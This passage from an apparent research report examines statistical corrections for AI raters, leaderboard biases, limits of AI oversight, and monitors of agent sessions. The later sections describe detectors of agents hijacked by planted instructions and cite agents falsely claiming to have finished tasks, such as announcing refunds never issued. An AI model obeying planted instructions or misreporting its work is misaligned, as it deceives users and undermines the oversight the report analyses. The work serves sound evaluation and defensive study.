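Prediction-powered inference works the other way round. It starts from the reference labels and uses the rater to adjust them. A tuned version called PPI++ calculates

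corrected score = share right in the calibration set + λ × (share accepted in the other answers − share accepted in the calibration set)

Suppose people check 200 of Model A's answers and find that 72% are right. The rater accepts 68% of those 200 answers and 66% of another 10,000. The 200 answers were probably slightly better than the model's usual answers, so the estimate should come down a little. If the difference between the two acceptance rates is given a weight of λ = 0.73, the estimate becomes 0.72 + 0.73 × (0.66 − 0.68), or about 70.5%.

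PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance. When there are many more rated answers than reference labels, the best value is close to s(1 − s)J / (p(1 − p)). λ falls towards zero as J does, so PPI++ gives less weight to a bad rater and relies more on the reference labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not reduce a bad rater's weight in this way.

The difference is large in practice. The table applies the two methods' variance formulas to a model with a true accuracy of 70%, using 10,000 rated answers and 200 reference labels. In this example, the rater is equally likely to make either kind of mistake.

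| Rater's J | Reference labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±6.4 points | ±5.3 points | ±4.1 points |
| 0.5 | ±6.4 points | ±12.2 points | ±5.6 points |
| 0.2 | ±6.4 points | ±34.3 points | ±6.2 points |

Someone who has reference labels could therefore do better by ignoring the AI rater than by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues worked out that, if the rater's two error rates are equal, the correction can beat reference labels alone only when J is above about 0.71, even with unlimited AI ratings. The rater in the running example exceeds this threshold, but the correction can help only for models with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%. The team also tested seven AI raters on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, a different test,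 even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on real human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per opponent. They treated the votes as the truth, gave each method 10% of them as reference labels, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the rater. Both raters predicted the votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The team repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, so a sound 90% interval should have contained the true win rate about 900 times.

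The uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of rater and opponent. It nearly always did when GPT-5.2 was the rater and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the opponent, because the rater's mistakes happened to cancel out. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide and so ruled out almost nothing. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should have and were 27 to 30 points wide, which was still too wide to separate similar models because they relied on fewer than 50 reference labels.

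Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, designed a method for cases where labels are scarce. It estimates the model's failure rate and the rater's error rates together, but limits the error rates to a range that is plausible given the reference labels. This can introduce a small bias but reduces random variation. On their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that grouped answers by the rater's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative.

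### What each correction needs

PPI++ looks better so far, but it needs fresh reference labels for every model. The labelled answers must be a random sample of those being scored, so that both sets contain about the same share of right answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs only the rater's error rates. If those are the same for every model, an evaluator can measure them once and correct the scores of any number of new models without further human work.

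Suppose the evaluator has reference labels only for an older model that was right half the time. On those answers, the running rater's mistakes cancel, so it accepts exactly 50%. The basic version of prediction-powered inference, which sets λ to 1, therefore makes no correction and leaves Model A's score at 66%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 70%. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in simulations where the calibration set and the test had different shares of right answers, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

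It also lets the evaluator choose how many right and wrong answers to put in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten of each and then using

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(a/b)

For the rater in the running example and a measured score of 66%, this means about one wrong answer for every two right ones. Most of Model A's answers are right, so its score depends more on how often the rater rejects right answers than on how often the rater accepts wrong ones.

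### Why a shared correction can point the wrong way

All of this assumes that the rater's error rates are the same for every model, but they are different for Model B. Correcting Model B's score with the rater's error rates on Model A gives (0.6725 − 0.1)/0.8 = 71.6%, compared with 70% for Model A. This increases Model B's false lead from 1.25 points to 1.6. With the rater's actual error rates on Model B, where J is 0.65, the formula gives Model B's true score of (0.6725 − 0.25)/0.65 = 65%.

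A formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by Fiedler (2026), gives the size of the error. Written in terms of wrong acceptances and rejections, it is

error = [(1 − s) × extra wrong acceptances − s × extra wrong rejections] / J

"Extra" means relative to the model that supplied the reference labels, and J is the rater's J on that model. For Model B, the error is 0.35 × 0.15/0.8, or 6.6 points. A given difference in error rates causes a larger error in the score when the rater is worse.

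Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. When the rater's J differed by only 0.05 between them, the shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often, even with a moderately good rater. In another set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.3 higher for the other. At the largest difference, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. PPI++, which used labels from both models, remained reliable throughout.

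The effect was much larger on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The raters saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to say whether it led to the right one. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals, were as follows:

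| Method | Rater: Mistral Large | Rater: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The uncorrected scores put Qwen clearly ahead, and the shared correction widened its lead. Both raters rejected about 25% of Gemma's right answers but less than 3% of Qwen's. Self-preference doesn't fully explain this gap, since one of the raters was a Gemma model. Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers, not far below the share that were actually right. But it also accepted about 60% of Qwen's wrong answers, so a correction based on Qwen's answers treated most of Gemma's accepted answers as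 wrongly accepted and cut Gemma's score to 24.4%.

With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan-Gladen correction no longer gave a wrong answer with high confidence, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead by a factor of about three. The overestimate was similar with both raters, which suggests that it came from the calibration questions they shared. When a rater is this weak, PPI++ depends almost entirely on those questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on them.

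Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction, and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have caught the problem in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the 95% interval for the difference was well away from zero. It would have missed the problem in maths, where the intervals for both raters included zero. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 5.7 to 8.9 points when the models were almost exactly equal. When two models are that close, an error too small to detect in a calibration set can still change which one ranks first.

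Raw scores sometimes give the right gap between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large greatly overestimated both models but put the gap at 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. Its J was below 0.2, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, it would have shown a gap of about half a point. The other rater put the wrong model ahead on the same questions. Similarly, on engineering questions, one rater got the gap exactly right and the other made it nearly eight times too large.

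Rater errors are most likely to cancel out when the models being compared write similarly and make similar mistakes, as two versions of one model might. They are less likely to cancel out when one model is much stronger, because an AI rater may miss more of that model's mistakes and so exaggerate its lead.

### Leaderboards based on human votes

Some evaluations use no AI raters. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry rule, which developers also use to train reward models. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them.

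In this case, the human raters' preferences for length and formatting can distort the ranking. Arena tries to remove their effect with "style control", which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry rule as if it were another competitor:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style

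The votes determine both γ and the models' strengths. One measure of style is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length, so 20 extra words matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. Other measures count headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been the default on Arena since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

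Adjusting for style can move models many places in a ranking. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's version of Arena. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in the amount of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, or about a 53% chance in an otherwise even contest. Although this advantage is small, many models were so close that adjusting for all the style features moved 36 of 116 by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard, which uses a different method, switching style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

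It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with a broad index of model capabilities. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the style features. The comparison covered only 38 models, so the drop after the formatting adjustment could easily be chance, but neither adjustment raised the correlation. Better models may also present their answers better, so style control may remove some real quality along with the bias. Separating quality from bias would take an experiment in which people vote on the same content in different styles.

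Raters' preference for bold text is an error if the leaderboard is meant to find the most accurate model, but not if it is meant to find the one people like best.

Even with ideal voters, developers can rise in the rankings by entering many models and promoting the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena let some companies do this and publish only the score they chose. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena still tests unreleased models under codenames. According to its *FAQ*, a tested model's score goes on the public leaderboard only if the company decides to release the model and it meets Arena's requirements.

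If a company enters ten identical models and chance shifts their ratings with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest-rated one will score about 15 points above its true level on average. With 27 models, the gap is about 20 points. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the top model on Arena won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a difference of about 56 points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, 15 points would be worth about five places. Real test versions aren't identical, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine.

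This advantage comes entirely from chance, so it shrinks as more people vote, unlike the effect of voters' taste for bold text. Hays and colleagues prove that submitting copies of a model can still benefit a company when the number of votes is limited, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry rule assumes. They propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict the company's order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy gains nothing from a lucky score. In simulations, this also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when companies ranked some of their own models incorrectly.

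A single rating per model can also mislead a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. They suggest that people comparing two near-copies focus on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the effect mainly distorts estimates of how often one version will beat another.

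## How can a rater be checked when no reliable answers exist?

All the methods for correcting a score depend on reference labels, which someone has to write. A person with an atlas can label the Danube sentence in a minute. Labelling a long proof or a plan to restructure a company may take an expert days, and if the model is better at the task than the expert, the label may be wrong where the model is right. AISI's research agenda starts from this situation. It assumes that people could in principle discover whether an output is good, for example from its consequences, but that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters.

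Good labels can be scarce even when experts still outperform models. *EuroExec* (2026) tested leading models on decisions that European executives face and found that they fell short of expert judgment. But the paper warns that adding newer models will become impractical, because the organisation will lose access to the experts who rated the first ones. Jain and colleagues rated single sentences instead of whole responses because good labels for sentences were easier to collect.

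One shortcut is to have an AI write the missing labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) did this for 39 of its 54 directories of code, using a model calibrated against expert scores for the other 15. As the paper acknowledges, its figures for raters' agreement with the "truth" therefore mostly measure agreement with another model, and all its models came from one family.

Checking a rater against another fallible rater's labels is circular, because the rater scores higher when it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. Suppose the running rater and the labeller are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on 100% and the running rater appears to have J = 1, although its accuracy is still 90%.

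Human labels can be circular too, if the people writing them have seen the AI's verdicts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends hiding both those verdicts and the researchers' expected result from labelers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) withheld every automated verdict from its annotators, but two people reading the same policy document still found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an AI agent had complied with it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that when experts disagree this much, measured accuracy can be deceptively low for anyone, human or AI.

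### How many labels can an AI rater save?

Prediction-powered inference, which combines a few reference labels with many AI ratings, might seem to solve the shortage. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt worked out how much it can help. Even with unlimited AI ratings, an evaluator who wants a given precision needs at least this share of the labels they would need without the rater:

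labels needed with the rater / labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the truth. The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of labelled answers and any unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average. If the rater's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the rater can save at most half of the labels.

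Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. A rater that accepts everything is also right 950 times, but its verdicts contain no information. At best, a rater with the same accuracy rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and the evaluator needs reference labels to tell which. In this best case ρ² is 0.47, so the evaluator still needs 53% of the labels it would need without the rater.

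The running rater is right about 90% of any model's answers, so the limit applies to it once a model is right at least 90% of the time. Its error rates stay the same throughout this table, but it becomes less useful as the model improves:

| Model's true accuracy | Rejections that are correct | Most labels the rater can save |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 70% | 79% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 39% |
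| 95% | 32% | 25% |
| 99% | 8% | 7% |

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings were usually well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models rated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 saved nearly half of the labels for some models but never reached half. Letting the rater express uncertainty helped a little. The same limit applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they rate.

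Later work gets around the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Shen and colleagues dropped strict unbiasedness, but their gains were modest. Another option is to use a rater that makes fewer mistakes than the model. A rater that makes half as many can save up to three quarters of the labels, rather than half. Such a rater is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised rater. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) built such raters for political content. They matched the experts' consensus about as well as the experts matched one another, which leading models couldn't do through prompting alone. But the method needs expert judgments to start with, so it doesn't work where no expert knows the answer.

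### Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

If a newer model is stronger, it is especially risky to assume that a rater will have the same error rates on it as on an older model whose answers experts can still grade. In the test mentioned earlier, from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the study, 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. This comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain why the stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch.

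The weaker models' solutions more often contained obvious errors, such as self-contradictions. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which made its wrong answer harder to recognise. But verifiers accepted right answers slightly more often when they came from stronger models.

These numbers would badly distort a corrected score. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from both models, and the stronger model is right 70% of the time. The verifier would then accept 91% of the stronger model's answers. Correcting that score with the error rates measured on the weaker model gives about 94%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected score.

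A better verifier doesn't necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when the problem is too hard for them. On hard problems, 39% of their wrong rejections involved such a mistake. On the hardest maths problems, J levelled off at about 0.3 even for the most capable verifiers tested. GPT-4o was also hardly more useful than a small Qwen model for filtering strong models' answers. Today's raters are much better, but they also have to rate much better models.

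### Why agreement among AI raters is weak evidence

Without reference labels, agreement among several AI raters is useful evidence if they make different mistakes, but shared blind spots limit its value. Suppose the rater in our running example wrongly accepts 10% of false sentences, and half of those errors come from blind spots shared by all similar raters, while the rest are independent. Three such raters will unanimously accept about 5% of false sentences, compared with 0.1% if all their errors were independent. Adding more similar raters will never bring the figure below 5%.

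Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

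Nine AI raters, working without an answer key, judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Using a rater from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral verdict.

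Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI raters will become less independent as people come to depend on them more. The study is correlational and measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The problem persists in newer models, since the nine that Kohli tested were worth only about two independent votes.

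Different types of AI rater may also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of AI rater. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may instead reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data weren't enough to distinguish those cases from shared blind spots.

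Treating agreement as correctness can even reverse a ranking. For example, a rater might grade 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Models C and D both get those 80 right. Model C also gets 5 of the other 20 right and shares the rater's mistake on the remaining 15, so it scores 95. Model D gets 15 of the other 20 right, so it scores only 85 despite being more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when every model correctly answers all the questions the rater gets right. Kim and colleagues found a milder version in real data, where raters overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

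Similarity between models also matters when one is trained on another's labels. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a range of language tasks, then trained larger models on the small models' labels. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

### What can replace reference labels?

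Each of these substitutes supplies some evidence about a rater, but leaves a different question open.

| Substitute | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How often the rater misses known kinds of mistake | Whether it catches the model's own mistakes |
| Tasks where experts know more than the rater | Its error rates on real answers | Its error rates on tasks beyond the experts |
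| Later outcomes | How often accepted outputs turn out badly | How rejected outputs would have turned out |
| Formal proofs | That a formal statement is true | Whether it expresses the intended problem |
| Statistical bounds | A range for the model's true score | Whether the bounds hold for a new model |

An evaluator who plants errors knows where they are without consulting an outside expert. *EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test whether 12 experts would notice faulty AI scores for teaching videos. The researchers changed some scores by at least two points and warned the experts only that the assistant could be wrong. Smaller errors would presumably be harder to notice.

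Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Changing one step of a correct solution often makes the rest inconsistent, similar to the contradictions that exposed weak models. Gupta and Joshi report that the maths reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, but researchers had created those answers by artificially corrupting correct ones. The reward model might accept a larger share of a strong model's own mistakes.

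Testing raters on questions that experts can answer avoids artificial errors. The evaluator hides the answers from the rater and uses them only to grade the rater's verdicts, as Zhou's and Goel's teams did. This can show that one way of rating works better than another, but whether the result holds on harder tasks is a guess. Fewer tasks are also suitable for this test as models improve.

Outcomes can reveal mistakes that no expert saw in advance, such as a plan that loses money. But they take time, and luck can make a good plan fail. They are also usually missing for rejected outputs, because nobody carries out a rejected plan. Suppose half of 1,000 plans are bad. The rater in the running example accepts 450 good plans and 50 bad ones, so 10% of the accepted plans fail. A far stricter rater that accepts 45 good plans and 5 bad ones has the same failure rate, although its J is only 0.08.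 Distinguishing the two raters by their outcomes would require trying some rejected plans, which could be dangerous.

Formal proofs come closest to removing the need for a trusted expert. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof, even one that no human could have found, but it certifies only the formal statement as written. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. Translating ordinary answers into formal statements adds another source of error. One system translated answers automatically and then looked for proofs, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Many questions, including whether a chatbot's advice is good, have no agreed formal version.

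Some biases can be measured without knowing the right answer. In one case, swapping the order of two summaries reversed a rater's verdict. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* recommends a similar test for style bias, which shows the rater the same content in two formats. A rater that passes such tests can still be wrong about the content. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that limits the effect of measured biases. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, and it can mislead if the evaluator has missed a larger bias.

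Bounds on the error rates are more informative about accuracy. If both of the running rater's error rates are between 5% and 15%, a measured score of 66% means the true accuracy is between about 64% and 76%. More AI ratings can't narrow this range. Justifying the bounds is difficult. Shen and colleagues calculate theirs from reference labels, using intervals that should contain the true error rate 75% of the time. If the rater accepts 10 of 100 false sentences, the interval runs from about 7% to 14%. With no labels, it runs from 12.5% to 87.5% for any rater, which is almost useless. Bounds taken from an older model can be worse, because they look precise even when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers, and no reasonable margin around that figure would have included the 83% it accepted from the stronger one.

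## Why do rare events demand so much of a monitoring rater?

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even a monitor that seldom flags harmless sessions can raise far more false alarms than correct alerts. In monitoring, a wrong rejection is a false alarm and a wrong acceptance is a missed case.

### How a good rater gives mostly false alarms

Suppose the rater in the running example watches 100,000 sessions in which people use an AI agent, and the agent misbehaves in 100 of them. The rater catches 90 of the bad sessions, but it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only 90 of its 10,080 alerts are real, so its precision is 0.9%.

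In general, if r is the base rate, a the wrong acceptance rate and b the wrong rejection rate,

precision = r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b]

The same formula is easier to interpret as odds:

real alerts / false alarms = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − a) / b]

The last fraction is how many times more likely the rater is to flag a bad session than a harmless one. For the rater in the running example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so an alert multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by nine. Those odds started at 1 to 999, so an alert raises them only to 1 to 111.

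| Base rate | Real alerts per 100,000 sessions | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9,999 | 0.09% |

Catching the last ten bad sessions would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the rater could raise no more than 90 false alarms, which means a wrong rejection rate of about 0.09% instead of 10%.

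Youden's J weights the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally, so it doesn't reflect how much false alarms matter when bad sessions are rare. For example, if one session in 1,000 is bad, a rater that misses 19.9% of bad sessions and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones has J = 0.8, and about 45% of its alerts are real. A rater with those two error rates swapped also has J = 0.8, but only 0.5% of its alerts are real.

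Long sessions make the target harder to reach. Many monitors check an agent's messages one by one and flag the session if any message looks suspicious. If each message has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a monitor would flag 4.9% of harmless 50-message sessions. To keep the false-alarm rate for whole sessions at 0.09%, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 55,000 messages. Errors within a session are probably correlated, which would make the real requirement somewhat less strict.

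The problem is older than AI agents. Axelsson described it in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on computer networks.

### Why benchmark scores hide the problem

Researchers usually fill their tests with bad cases, because a realistic sample would contain too few to study. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of systems that look for attacks or other abnormal behaviour in records of what agents did. In the test sets that contained both normal and bad cases, between 16% and 86% were bad. None of the evaluations varied that share to see what would happen if attacks were rarer.

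Accuracy is the least informative score, since a rater that accepts everything does well on it. Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision with recall, the share of bad cases that the monitor catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the mix of cases in the test because it includes precision. With the same error rates, the rater in the running example has an F1 of 0.90 when half the cases are bad and 0.02 when one in a thousand is.

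F1 can also favour a monitor that flags everything, even though such a monitor is useless on real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether raters can predict that a series of innocent-looking steps will end in an unethical act. Half of its cases end that way, so a rater that always predicts an unethical act has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest language model in the test, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. A model from the same family with more than six times as many parameters scored 0.510, and three specialised safety models scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

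The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the base rate, which is also its weakness. It summarises performance at every threshold, including ones that would flag a third of harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues show that a high AUROC guarantees little. They tested detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions in which an attacker may have hijacked an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Attacks were common in the test, so they calculated what precision would be if only 2% of sessions contained one. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a base rate of 0.1%.

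| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of which tools the agent used and how | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Small neural network that also reads the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

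At the 2% base rate, the statistical model raises 12.2 false alarms for every correct alert, despite an AUROC of 0.879. The neural network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It catches the most attacks in the table, but most of its alerts are false.

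Precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. The statistical model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell apart from attacks. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A company whose staff often do unusual but legitimate things would therefore get lower precision than the benchmark suggests.

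The false alarm rate can change just as much between datasets. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions on AgentDrift but 3.8% on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs. One detector, which learned only which words were typical of attacks, was almost perfect on AgentDrift and no better than chance on AgentDojo. It had learned quirks of how AgentDrift's synthetic sessions were written, such as how often they contained "2026". A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on its own traffic, and do so again as that traffic changes or if it trains the agent against the monitor.

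Most benchmarks are too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter when misbehaviour is rare. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 harmless ones. A monitor that raised no false alarms on the harmless examples could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.2% (the 95% upper limit). If 0.1% of sessions were bad, a monitor with that false-alarm rate that caught 90% of them would have a precision of 31%. Even a perfect score on this benchmark couldn't establish that half of a monitor's alerts would be real.

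### Fixing the number of false alarms

Monitors are hard to compare when each uses a different threshold. Yang and colleagues asked 22 language models for yes-or-no verdicts and found that models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. Some of those models may be better at recognising misbehaviour, while others may just be more inclined to say yes.

A fairer comparison gives every monitor the same limit on false alarms, as Pramod and colleagues do with their 10% budget. They argue that a fixed budget also matches how people run monitors in practice, because the budget depends on how many alerts staff can review. A developer can also set the threshold on ordinary sessions without knowing how common misbehaviour is, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

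The result's usefulness depends on how realistic the budget is. One of Pramod and colleagues' monitors caught 99.7% of hijacked agents within the 10% budget, but at a base rate of 0.1% its precision would be about 1%, barely above the running rater's. Earlier work they cite let reviewers audit 2% of sessions. A team that can read 200 alerts from 100,000 sessions needs a budget of about 0.2%, and the best monitor at 10% may not be the best at 0.2%.

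Some monitors can't meet a low limit on false alarms at any threshold. On Pramod and colleagues' ten-point scale of suspicion, raising the threshold reduces false alarms until it reaches 10, but if a monitor gives 10 to a quarter of harmless sessions, the developer can flag only all of those sessions or none. If the developer flags any sessions at all, the false alarm rate can't fall below the share of harmless sessions that score 10.

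In the tests with hijacked agents, that floor was 63% for one monitor and 86% for another. These monitors judged whether the conversation contained a harmful request. Every session in this part of the benchmark contained one, planted by an attacker, and a session counted as harmless if the agent ignored it. The problem disappeared when the researchers had the 63% monitor judge the agent's actions instead, and this was the version that caught 99.7% of hijacked agents.

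Finer scores can help separate ties. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings for most monitors, which allows 46 possible scores instead of ten, but this doesn't help when all five ratings are 10. Another option is to review a random sample of the tied sessions. If 63% of harmless sessions and all the bad ones share the highest score, reviewing as many as a 10% budget allows would catch only about 16% of the bad ones. The running rater has the same limitation because it only accepts or rejects, so no threshold can lower its 10% false alarm rate.

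### Can a simpler detector do better?

A less capable rater can be the better monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't, such as a customer service agent that announces a refund it never issued. The sessions came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and checks the company's database to see what happened.

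Advani trained a simple detector on the words and two-word phrases in these sessions, then compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five AI raters. Both ranked sessions by how suspicious they looked, and people would review a fixed share from the top of each list.

| Share of sessions reviewed | False claims caught by the detector | False claims caught by the AI rater | Most that any rater could catch in the AI rater's sample |
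|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | about 11% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | about 22% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | about 45% |

Advani summarises the difference as four to eight times as many false claims caught for the same amount of review. The comparison isn't quite fair, because false claims made up about 7% of the detector's sample but nearly half of the AI rater's (last column, derived from the reported precision and recall). When nearly half of sessions are bad, reviewing a tenth of all sessions can't catch most of the bad ones, however good the rater is.

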